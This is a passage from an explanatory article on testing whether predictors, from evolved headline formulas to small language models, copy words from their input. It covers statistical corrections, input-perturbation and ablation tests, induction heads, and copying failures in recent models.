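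The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of checks. Each interval is then allowed an error of 0.05/30, or 0.17 percent, making it a 99.83 percent interval. The chance that at least one of the 30 intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 5 percent. This holds even when the checks depend on one another, as they do here. The six predictors may share the same 50 headlines, and an output that matches the first word usually can't also match the third.

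| Copies in 50 | One check | Thirty checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93 to 100% | 87 to 100% |
| 45 | 78 to 97% | 70 to 99% |

The correction widens the intervals, but a predictor whose copy rate might be 87 percent instead of 93 would still be judged a copier. Arawjo recommends the Šidák procedure, a slightly less strict correction, for intervals that must all hold at once. With 30 checks, it allows a 0.171 percent chance of error per interval instead of 0.167, so the choice makes no practical difference.

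The correction works only if the number of checks is known. Someone who notices a pattern while reading outputs has in effect checked every pattern they would have noticed, such as copying the longest word or the only place name. Testing the pattern on a fresh sample avoids this problem. If the first 50 items suggest that one predictor copies the first word, and the second 50 are used to test only that pattern, the interval from the second 50 needs no correction.

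### Near-duplicates and leaked items

So far, every item has counted as a separate piece of evidence. This overstates the evidence if the sample contains groups of similar items. For example, a newspaper may publish nearly the same headline every week for its weather report or market summary, and testing a predictor on five versions of that headline provides little more evidence than testing it on one.

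Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared samples of 100 problems drawn from different numbers of templates, using a maths test with many variants of each template. With 100 templates, the score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

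The usual correction divides the number of items by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74. If 50 headlines formed ten groups of five with the same ρ, the design effect would be 3.96, and the sample would be worth about 13 independent headlines.

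When every output is a copy, the sample has no variation from which to estimate ρ. The worst case is then to count each group as a single item. With ten copies in ten, the exact interval runs from 69 to 100 percent, which still indicates a copier. When results are mixed, ρ can be estimated from other data, as Qiu did. Correcting for groups from the sample alone is risky when there are few groups. With ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85 percent of the time.

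Similarity between the sample and the training text causes a different problem, called leakage. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes leakage as any feature of a test that gives a model information it should not have, and cites a survey that found it in hundreds of machine-learning papers. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) traced all 753 rows of a test set on women's employment, including the answers, to a model's training data.

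Leakage can also be partial. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that 23.2 percent of the test items in one task of bAbI, a set of reasoning puzzles about short stories, also appeared in the training set. In another task, 80.2 percent of the test items matched a training item when only the question and the sentences needed to answer it were compared. A search for identical items would miss those that differ only in irrelevant sentences.

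A more thorough check is to find the nearest training item to each test item. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compares each of 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 pieces of training subtitles, using four measures of similarity, and finds no match of 0.8 or higher. The same search works for headlines, though any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

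Leakage is more likely to make the measured copy rate too low than too high. A large network that has memorised a headline can return its true last word, even if it copies the first word of headlines it hasn't memorised. This matters much less for evolved predictors, because a formula with 27 parts can't memorise headlines.

### What 50 items cannot show

If none of the 50 outputs is a copy, the exact interval runs from 0 to 7 percent. The predictor may still copy on some kinds of input that the sample happened to miss. When the true copy rate is r, the chance of seeing no copies in n items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the number of items needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one copy:

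| True copy rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Enlarging a random sample is a slow way to find rare copying. For example, a predictor might copy when the input contains an unfamiliar name. If 1 percent of inputs contain one, a random sample of 50 has only a 39 percent chance of including any such input. It is better to draw 50 of them on purpose and report their copy rate separately.

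The count also doesn't identify the cause of the copying. A formula might produce exactly the first word's vector, or a blend of several words' vectors that the decoder turns into the first word. It might also follow a rule such as "repeat the subject of the headline", which usually gives the first word because headlines often begin with their subject. All three could produce the same 50 outputs. Telling them apart requires looking at the vector before decoding or changing the input to see how the output changes.

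A small sample is also poor at ranking two good models. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, even when the models are compared item by item. If the models answer with some randomness, asking each question several times helps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeating questions would not help with the headline formulas, which always give the same answer to the same input.

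Statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question can get more information from a test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for more accurate benchmarking. According to Arawjo, the paper also cautions that very small tests limit what any standard method can do.

### What the headline study's 50 items established

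Manzoni and colleagues reported that the formulas for 50 and 100 dimensions returned an input word every time, almost always the first one, but they gave no count of the copies.

Taken literally, the first half of that report means 50 out of 50, so these formulas return some input word on at least about 93 percent of headlines. The result for the first word is described only as "almost always", without a count. A count of 48 would give an interval from 86 to 99.5 percent, and 45 would give 78 to 97 percent. Even 40, which few people would call "almost always", would give 66 to 90 percent. All of these intervals are far above any plausible base rate for headlines, so the missing count affects only the precision of the finding.

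The researchers found the pattern by reading through the completions, but this doesn't seriously weaken the evidence. Even if they would have noticed any of 1,000 different patterns, correcting for 1,000 checks still gives a lower limit of 81 percent when 50 out of 50 completions fit the pattern.

The formulas from the 30 runs all completed the same 50 headlines, so their 1,500 outputs are not independent. The agreement between runs shows that the search reliably finds formulas that behave this way on these headlines, but any estimate of how often the behaviour occurs on other headlines is still based on a sample of 50.

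The sample shows less about the formulas for 10 to 25 dimensions. They missed the true word every time, so their exact accuracy could be anything up to about 7 percent. Without a count of the new words they supplied, we can't put a limit on how often they copied.

The researchers had a much better sample in their later test on 10,000 headlines. With a few more lines of code, they could have compared each decoded output with the five input words as well as the true word. That way, they would have measured a copy rate near 95 percent to within about half a percentage point and confirmed the pattern on headlines other than those that first suggested it.

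## Changing the input to see what the prediction depends on

A high copy rate does not show which rule produces the copies. A researcher can distinguish between rules such as "repeat the first word" and "repeat the subject" by changing the input so that the rules predict different words, running the predictor again, and checking which rule the new output fits.

### Five changes to one headline

In the invented headline "Farmers donate hay to struggling farmers", the last word repeats the first. Given the first five words, a predictor that copies the first word and one that models language both correctly return "farmers". The table shows what each should return after five changes to the input.

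The last column is for an averaging rule, which adds the five word vectors with equal weights. It gives the cosine between the rule's old and new outputs, assuming different words have perpendicular vectors of length 1.

| Change | New input | First-word copier | Models language | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the suspected word | Strangers donate hay to struggling | strangers | farmers | 0.80 |
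| Replace all the others | Farmers protest over new water | farmers | rules, laws | 0.20 |
| Move the right word elsewhere | Hay farmers donate to struggling | hay | farmers, families | 1.00 |
| Add a distractor | Bakers, farmers donate to struggling | bakers | families, farmers | 0.80 |
| Delete the suspected word | (filler) donate hay to struggling | the filler | farmers | 0.89 |

A formula with five inputs has no room for a sixth word, so the distractor, "bakers", pushes out "hay". Deletion needs a filler for the same reason. A vector of zeros would leave a copier with nothing to decode, so the average of all word vectors is a better choice, and a copier then returns the same word for every headline. (The 0.89 assumes that the filler adds nothing to the sum.)

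If the suspected word is replaced and the output becomes the new word, the predictor is copying whatever word is in that position. If the output stays "farmers", the predictor isn't copying from that position. If the output changes to a third word, this shows only that the prediction depends on the suspected word, as a good prediction often should.

Replacing the other four words tests whether the prediction also depends on them. A copier's output can't change, while the output of a predictor that models language nearly always should.

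Moving the correct word to another position shows whether a rule depends on the word or on its position. A rule that repeats the subject still returns "farmers", but the position copier now returns "hay". The averaging rule returns the same output as before, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This makes it easy to recognise, since even shuffling the words into nonsense doesn't change its output.

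A distractor test keeps the right word in the input but puts a wrong one in the place the predictor is suspected of copying from, to show which of the two it gives a higher probability. Deletion shows what the predictor does when there is nothing to copy. If it does better after deletion than with a distractor, it has some other ability that doesn't show when it copies.

One headline proves little, so it is best to make each change to about 50 and put the same exact interval around the result as for a copy rate. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, define a suitable measure for a different task. For headlines it becomes

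follow rate = P( f(x′) = w′ᵢ, given that f(x) = wᵢ and w′ᵢ ≠ wᵢ )

where x is the original input, x′ the changed one, and wᵢ and w′ᵢ the words at the suspected position before and after. The condition restricts the count to headlines on which the predictor seemed to copy in the first place. A position copier has a follow rate of 1.

Recording the output vector before decoding also helps. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the sum 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ decoded to the first word. It probably still does if we replace the other four words, but the cosine between the old and new vectors is only 0.50. For a formula that returns w₁ itself, the cosine is 1.

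### Small language models that copy the last number

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) makes the fullest use of these changes on language models. Its main experiments tested three models with 1 to 3 billion weights (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems told as short stories. Models of this size need to write out their working to solve these problems, yet earlier work had found that shuffling the steps of the working does surprisingly little harm.

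Liu supplied the working as if the model had already written it, added a marker that announces the final answer, and let the model continue. The tests used problems that the model could solve on its own, between 228 and 335 per model. To corrupt a number, Liu changed it by about 30 percent. These are the percentages of right answers (the rows cover slightly different sets of problems):

| Working the model received | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
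|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Steps corrupted, right answer kept | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| All numbers corrupted | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Steps correct, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Steps correct, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No working | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Corrupting the steps made almost no difference as long as the right answer was still there. When the steps were correct but the number after them was wrong, the models did about as badly as when every number was wrong. Qwen and Llama returned that wrong number more than 90 percent of the time, and Gemma did so 57 percent of the time.

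The deletion test, shown in the row for working cut off before the answer, keeps about 80 percent of the text. All three models did better on it than with a wrong number at the end. Copying the last remaining number would have been right on only 1 or 2 percent of these problems, so the models must have done some arithmetic. This was mostly a single step. In about three quarters of the problems, one operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer. Qwen was right on 45 percent of those problems and 23 percent of the rest. The models could sometimes finish the calculation, but they nearly always failed to when a number was already in the answer's place. Liu leaves open whether copying suppresses the arithmetic or simply happens before it.

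Gemma's figures call for some caution. It got only 60 percent right even with correct working, and an appendix gives 99.7 percent for what should be the same measurement.

### The position matters, but so does the wording

In the distractor test, Liu left the correct working and answer in place and added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." When the wrong number differed from the right one by 1, Qwen and Llama both returned it 95 percent of the time. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, they returned it 88 and 87 percent of the time. Adding a sentence that repeated the right answer did not lower accuracy. Adding one without a number lowered Qwen's accuracy to 78 percent but hardly affected Llama, so a small part of Qwen's errors may come from the extra sentence itself rather than the wrong number.

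Liu then kept the number and its position fixed and changed only the words around it. The table gives the percentage of answers that were the wrong number.

| Added text | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is 45" | 89 | 88 |
| "But wait, actually it should be 45" | 77 | 85 |
| "45" | 45 | 26 |
| "Note: 45" | 21 | 34 |

These models copy a number that the text presents as the answer, with a strong bias toward the last one. A model that copied purely by position would have the same score in every row.

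The test that moves the right answer supports this. Liu shuffled the other steps and placed the step containing the answer at five different points. Qwen's accuracy rose slowly from 61 percent with that step first to 69 percent with it three quarters of the way through, then jumped to 99 percent with it last. Llama's accuracy at the same points was 67, 77 and 96 percent. A program that always returned the last number would have failed on nearly every problem in which the answer came first, so the models can often find the answer elsewhere when no other number is presented as the answer.

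The models also differed in which distractors they returned. When the distractor was a subtotal from an earlier step, Qwen still returned it 86 percent of the time, but Llama did so only 25 percent of the time. Gemma returned the distractor only 12 to 19 percent of the time on 196 problems where it could handle the format. Liu left Gemma out of the main comparison because it did badly even without a distractor.

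### How far the result extends

All of these tests used working that Liu had supplied or altered. As a check, Liu let the models write their own working for 500 problems. The final answer matched the last number in the working 96 to 97 percent of the time, and 91 to 96 percent of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu interprets this as the same copying. It is weaker evidence than the distractor tests, because a model that calculated carefully, made a mistake in the last step and reported the result would produce the same match. Liu did not add distractors in this test.

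Copying was much weaker in two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B returned a distractor 9.5 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so between 4.5 and 32 percent of the time, depending on the kind of distractor. Both still failed almost completely when every number was wrong. But when Liu corrupted the steps and kept the right answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 95 percent for Qwen and to about 80 percent for Llama, whereas the smaller models' accuracy had barely changed. The larger models also seem to take the answer from the text, but their output depends more on whether that answer fits the rest of the text. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and both are tiny by late-2026 standards.

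A 1.5-billion-weight model trained to reason at length still returned distractors 71 percent of the time. The main result also held on new arithmetic problems and with answer markers that were unlikely to have been in the models' training data, but it may not hold outside arithmetic. On logic puzzles with letters for answers, shuffling the steps cut Qwen's accuracy from 90 to 40 percent and Llama's from 43 to 9 percent, so the order of the steps mattered much more than in arithmetic.

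### Looking inside the predictor

One can also read an evolved formula directly. If the third word doesn't appear in it, the output can't depend on that word. But a word can appear without affecting the output. In w₁ + (w₅ − w₅), for example, the fifth word cancels out, and evolved programs often contain parts like this that have no effect. Reading the formula also doesn't show what happens at the decoding step, where the headline formulas seem to have turned into copiers. A quick additional check is to replace one input at a time with the average word vector, everywhere it appears in the formula, and count how many decoded outputs change.

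Researchers often look instead for information in a neural network's internal states, for example by training a simple program to recover a text's topic from them. If the program succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it to predict the next word. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, using sequences that began with random symbols and then repeated whichever symbol had been most frequent. During the random part, knowing the most frequent symbol so far does not help predict the next one, yet small Transformers still represented it, partly because later positions can use what earlier ones have stored and partly because the same weights operate at every position.

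Switching off part of the network gives better evidence of whether the model uses that part. Studies of copying usually switch off attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each gather information from earlier words in their own way. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the two common methods. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a data set, which is less likely to produce internal values that never occur in normal use.

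Liu ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to the right answer in the working, then switched off the top five and tested the models on separate problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 99 to 79 percent, while switching off five random heads had no effect. Of Llama's 21 wrong answers, none was a number copied from the working, and 14 were two or three times the right answer. Gemma's accuracy fell by 5 points. Qwen's didn't fall until Liu switched off many more heads, and it took 17 to halve it. So copying seems to depend on a few heads in Llama and to be spread over many in Qwen.

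These results depend partly on what replaces a head's output. When Liu replaced the output of one Gemma head with zero, the score fell by 19 points, but using the head's average output lowered it by only half a point. The two methods gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where removing the five most important arithmetic heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its arithmetic performance by 60 percent with zeros and 55 percent with averages.

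### When a switched-off head misleads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested attention-head ablation on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model was given four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang found several ways that ablation can lead to a wrong conclusion.

One programming mistake is to try to remove an attention head by zeroing a slice of the layer's final output. The layer has already mixed the heads' outputs by that point, so this removes a little of every head rather than all of one. Huang found this mistake in an existing program. The program's estimates of how much each head mattered had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and none of the five heads it ranked highest were in the correct top five. Liu's code avoids this mistake by removing each head before the mixing.

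Accuracy can also hide the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying items right, and at that level, removing a head can make a word much less probable without changing the model's first choice. Removing five heads left Qwen's accuracy at 100 percent in Liu's test, but those heads may still have contributed. Huang measured the log probability of the right word instead. Removing one of the top five heads reduced that probability by about a third on average, compared with 3 percent for a random head.

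A real effect may still not be specific to copying. Huang's five heads also mattered for an unrelated arithmetic task, and in a larger run, chance could explain their extra importance for copying.

Other components can also make up for a missing one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged whether statements were true. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly follows a straight line,

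contribution = a + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal from the main component: 1 is normal, 0 means no signal and −1 means a reversed one. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight, which pushes against the main signal all the time. Suppose a is 1 and γ is −2. The component then contributes −1 normally and +1 once the signal is gone, so it offsets part of the loss without having detected that anything is missing. Of 81 components, 68 fitted the line and 52 of those were counterweights. A small drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head does little.

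### Altered inputs may be unlike anything in training

Because a predictor learns from ordinary text, its response to a mangled headline in an input test might be poor evidence of how it treats normal headlines.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that, with one trained model, the changed input must have caused the changed output, since nothing else changed. But they argue that training never determined how the model should respond to such an input, so the response depends on accidents such as the random weights it started from. For example, if a model has learned to rate single words as positive or negative, its rating of a blank symbol it has never seen is not evidence of what it learned.

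Their remedy is to also train the model on inputs with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets. But this produces a new model, and judging an existing predictor requires altered inputs that look like normal text.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) shows how much the choice of alteration matters. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh altered film-review sentences and counted how many were stranger to a language model than 99 percent of the originals. For the general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, deleting words made 20 to 81 percent of the sentences that strange, depending on which words were deleted. Replacing words with a blank symbol did so for more than 90 percent, and using a second language model to fill the gaps with fluent text did so for 1 to 11 percent. None of the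 alterations had much effect on a version of Gemma trained specifically on film reviews.

Replacement is usually safer than deletion. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) replaces one part of an input with the same part of another real example. This works for headlines too. The first word of one headline can replace the first word of another, provided the result still reads like a headline.

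The objection has some force for Liu's inputs, which were fluent but contradictory, because correct working rarely ends in a wrong answer. On ordinary problems the last number is the right answer, so training does little to make a model follow the working when the two disagree. But strangeness alone can't explain the copying, because a stray "Note: 45" is just as odd in that place as a false conclusion, and the models returned its number far less often.

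Changing the input shows what the predictor depends on, which may differ from what the next word actually depends on. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, could compare the two because the data came from a known rule. Simulated players chose repeatedly among four slot machines with drifting payouts, and models learned to predict their choices. In one version, the players' preferences depended only on past payouts. A language model's log loss was 0.39 (in natural logarithms) when it could see the payouts and 0.48 when it had trained without them, while guessing uniformly would give 1.39. Past choices were nearly enough to predict the next one, because players tend to stay with a machine that pays.

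Xie then gave the models trained with payouts another player's payouts. The loss rose by 2.07 under the true rule, but by only 0.08 to 0.46 for three neural networks. All three networks predicted well, but responded far too weakly to the payouts, which drove the choices. Likewise, if a headline predictor's output barely changes when "tax" is replaced with "gun", we can conclude that it makes little use of the word, but the word may still be important in headlines. Data generated by a known rule provide one of the few ways to check whether a predictor responds by the right amount.

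### A good score on part of the input

A different test removes part of the input before training. One could evolve headline formulas that take only the first word as input and compare their fitness with that of formulas that take all five. If the scores are equal, the first word is enough to reach that score. The five-word formulas may still use the other four words, because they are different programs from the one-word formulas.

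Researchers have argued over this point for years, mostly about natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a widely used data set, programs given only the second sentence reach about 70 percent accuracy, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences left clues to the answer, such as using certain words more often in contradictions.

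Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warned in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a data set can be flawed even if a program that sees only part of each input fails on it. They hid a code letter in each sentence of a pair. A followed by B meant "follows", A followed by F meant "contradicts", and A followed by D meant "neither", with similar triples for other letters. Neither letter alone reveals the label, so a program that sees one sentence has to guess, but one that sees both can score 100 percent without understanding either sentence.

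They also found a natural case in SNLI, where adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. This solved 15 percent of the examples that had seemed to need real understanding. For instance, the word "camera" was enough to mark "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because children in front of cameras are usually smiling. Checking each position in a headline separately can therefore miss a crude rule that uses two words together.

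In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model ignores part of its input when the rest is enough to find the answer. They took examples that a program could solve from part of the input, and rewrote the rest so that the right answer changed. A model that used only the unchanged part would get all of these wrong. On 600 such examples, a model trained on full inputs scored between 75 and 90 percent for every kind of change but one, where it scored 42 percent. It had learned to use both sentences of the input, even though one would often have been enough.

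The title of that paper is too general. Elazar and colleagues automated the test by swapping in an unrelated first sentence, after which the answer should nearly always be "neither". The models changed their answer at least 97 percent of the time on the RTE data set, but only 47 to 82 percent of the time on MNLI, so they were often ignoring the first sentence there. Adding pairs with an unrelated first sentence to the training data raised one model's figure on MNLI from 71.5 to 99.7 percent without affecting its accuracy. However, a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would also pass this test.

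Success on part of the input is not always a fault, either. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All did much better than chance. Their written reasoning included some shallow tricks, such as picking the untidiest number, but the models often guessed what the missing question was. On a set of school science questions, when a model did this and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it chose the wrong option.

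Xu and Gao applied both kinds of test to the same models. The models read a 30-step log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a text game and had to find the step where it went wrong. The researchers who built the data set had inserted the errors, and by accident the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error in 310 of 311 logs. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7 percent of the time, which shows that the logs contain a cue to the answer. GPT-4.1, a general language model, scored 59 percent. To find out which models used the cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error.

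GPT-4.1 lost 4 points. Four models trained on this data set had scored almost 100 percent, and they lost between 31 and 99 points. But at most 8 percent of their answers changed to the new last step. These models depended on the cue but rarely followed it, so measuring only how often they followed it would have missed the dependence.

A distractor can make a copier answer wrongly even when the copier doesn't repeat it. When Liu put a wrong number after correct steps, Gemma returned that number 57 percent of the time and the right answer 1 percent of the time. Anyone who runs a distractor test should therefore report how much the distractor lowers accuracy as well as how often the predictor copies it.

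## Telling useful copying from a shortcut

Changing the input can show that a predictor copies, but not that copying is a mistake. Text repeats itself, so a good predictor has to repeat some of it. A novel that mentions "the Dursleys" once will mention them again, and a Java program that contains "public static void" usually contains it several times. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples and reports that almost a third of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text it examined completed a pair that had already occurred in the same passage.

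### How a language model copies by matching

An induction head is an attention head that completes the pattern A B … A with B. It needs help from a second head in an earlier layer. Take the article that mentions "Premier Napthine" and later reaches the word "Premier" again:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each word attends to the word just before it and stores a record of that word. The position of "Napthine" now carries the mark "preceded by Premier".
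2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Premier" searches for a position with that mark, and finds "Napthine".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "Napthine" as the next word.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training text.

The main early evidence comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed an attention head. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also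 happened at that time. Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of the improvement.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of what language models learn from their input. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, but medium and correlational for large models.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later identified a second copying route, through heads that copy whole words. Models split a rare word such as "waxwing" into several tokens, so a head that copies the whole word should raise the probability of the second token before the model has produced the first. The paper used this test to find such heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. These heads mostly attend to the end of the next word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning,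 whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next token.

When Feucht and colleagues disabled the whole-word heads in Llama-2-7b, the model became worse at translating words and giving synonyms but could still copy text exactly. With the token heads disabled instead, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it should have copied. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a short Python loop as a single line with the same meaning. A copy rate that counts only exact matches would miss copying that preserves the meaning but changes the wording.

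### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tested how much a model depends on copying by removing the reward for it. They trained two models with 1 billion weights on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one of them normally. For the other, called HAPAX after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the model's input. This excluded 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7 percent, from the loss, although the model still received them as input.

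| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random sequence (after 5,000 steps) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Loss on held-out text (after 5,000 steps) | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| 34 tasks that call for a new answer (end of training) | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

HAPAX lost most of its ability to copy. A third model, whose loss left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 percent on the random sequences and had a loss of 2.70. Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore doesn't explain the difference.

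HAPAX could still work out a task from examples. In a typical task, the input pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, and the model should answer "Cairo". Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples, the ordinary model's score fell by more than 5 points, so part of its original score had come from copying.

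This evidence weakens the 2022 hypothesis. HAPAX had fewer and weaker induction heads, yet it learned the tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also found that the older measure, which compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, mostly reflects copying. The two models improved by about the same amount with longer input on tokens that matching could not predict.

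It is harder to say how much ordinary prediction relies on copying. The 31.7 percent share is probably too high, because it includes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without looking back. The gap in loss is also hard to interpret. If all of it came from the omitted tokens, HAPAX would have given them about a thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model did.

But the HAPAX rule discouraged copying as well as removing practice at it. It left out of the loss the tokens that copying a match would have predicted correctly and kept those it would have got wrong, so the best strategy was never to copy a match. The model seems to have learned this. Its accuracy at repeating natural text fell as training went on, and of the ten heads that matched earlier text best, six lowered the probability of the right token, compared with two in the ordinary model. The loss gap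 therefore reflects both the benefit of copying and the harm from learning to avoid it. Avoiding copying probably also inflated HAPAX's result in the last row of the table, where every answer in the examples is wrong.

The experiment used small models, mostly with one run of each, and a model with 2.8 billion weights gave a similar result. Within those limits, it shows that copying greatly reduces loss but is not the basis of everything else a model learns to do with its input.

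### When matching is the shortcut

A model that has to reproduce a text exactly should track its position in the text, because matching recent letters can lead it to the wrong place if the text repeats itself. Suppose the input is "a b c a b c a b d" and the model has copied everything except the last letter. A rule that matches the last two letters finds "a b" three times in the input, followed twice by "c" and once by "d", so it favours "c" even though the right letter is "d".

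*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested copying in June 2026 on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. In one task, the models copied strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. Some strings were 95 percent one symbol. Others were built by repeatedly doubling a string, with a random symbol between the two copies, so they contained many repeated stretches. In another task, the models turned 200 to 500 measurements from a repeating signal into a Python list, which only requires copying the numbers and adding brackets. All five models made errors on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 percent.

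Another test kept the length at 1,000 letters and varied only the repetition. Each string was a block of 4 to 10 letters repeated many times, with some letters then changed at random. The more blocks stayed unchanged, the less often the three models in this test copied the string correctly. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for Gemini, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

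The network's design partly explains the failure. Transformers usually represent position by how far apart two tokens are. In a copying task, the distance from each output token back to its source depends on the length of the text, so no single distance works for every input. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proves that a one-layer Transformer of this kind can't copy all strings of up to five symbols, even when the strings use only two different symbols. Two layers are enough to copy much longer strings, so larger models are capable of the task and fail because of what they learn.

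The proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row and a column, and starts a new row at each line break. If the copy begins on a new line, each token's source is always one row up, at a fixed column offset. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text, then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. These are the percentages of strings with many repeated stretches that the models copied correctly:

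| Position information | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rows and columns | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The change did not appear to harm performance elsewhere, with an average score of 46.8 percent on common-sense tests, compared with 45.9 for the standard design. But the method depends on line breaks, and the version that learns its own rows and columns has had only small tests. Smaller models with 2D-RoPE also did worse on the longest strings, unless they had trained on much more text.

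*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stop copying at the right point. Four of the latest models were given strings of 30 to 3,000 letters to copy. They copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter, stopping either too early or far too late. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters. Each letter in such a run is easy to predict, but the end is hard to predict because it depends only on the number of letters.

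Standard attention has trouble keeping that count. An attention head returns a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, and averaging identical vectors gives the same result whatever their weights. Guo and colleagues prove that, after a long enough run of b's, one more b does not change a Transformer's predictions at all if the model has limited numerical precision and its only position information is an adjustment to attention that stops changing beyond some distance. If such a model correctly outputs the last b, it must then keep outputting b's. The proof does not cover the position method that most current models use, although small models with that method also failed in the experiments.

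Their remedy rotates the retrieved vectors by an angle that depends on distance, so that the result itself records how far the copy has got. Four heads record the distance from the start as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. For the 300th letter the remainders are 0, 6, 3 and 1, and this combination doesn't recur for another 5,005 letters. Guo and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. This is the percentage copied perfectly near that length, averaged over three runs:

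| Position information | Random letters | Long runs | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Standard (RoPE) | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| Rotated vectors | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

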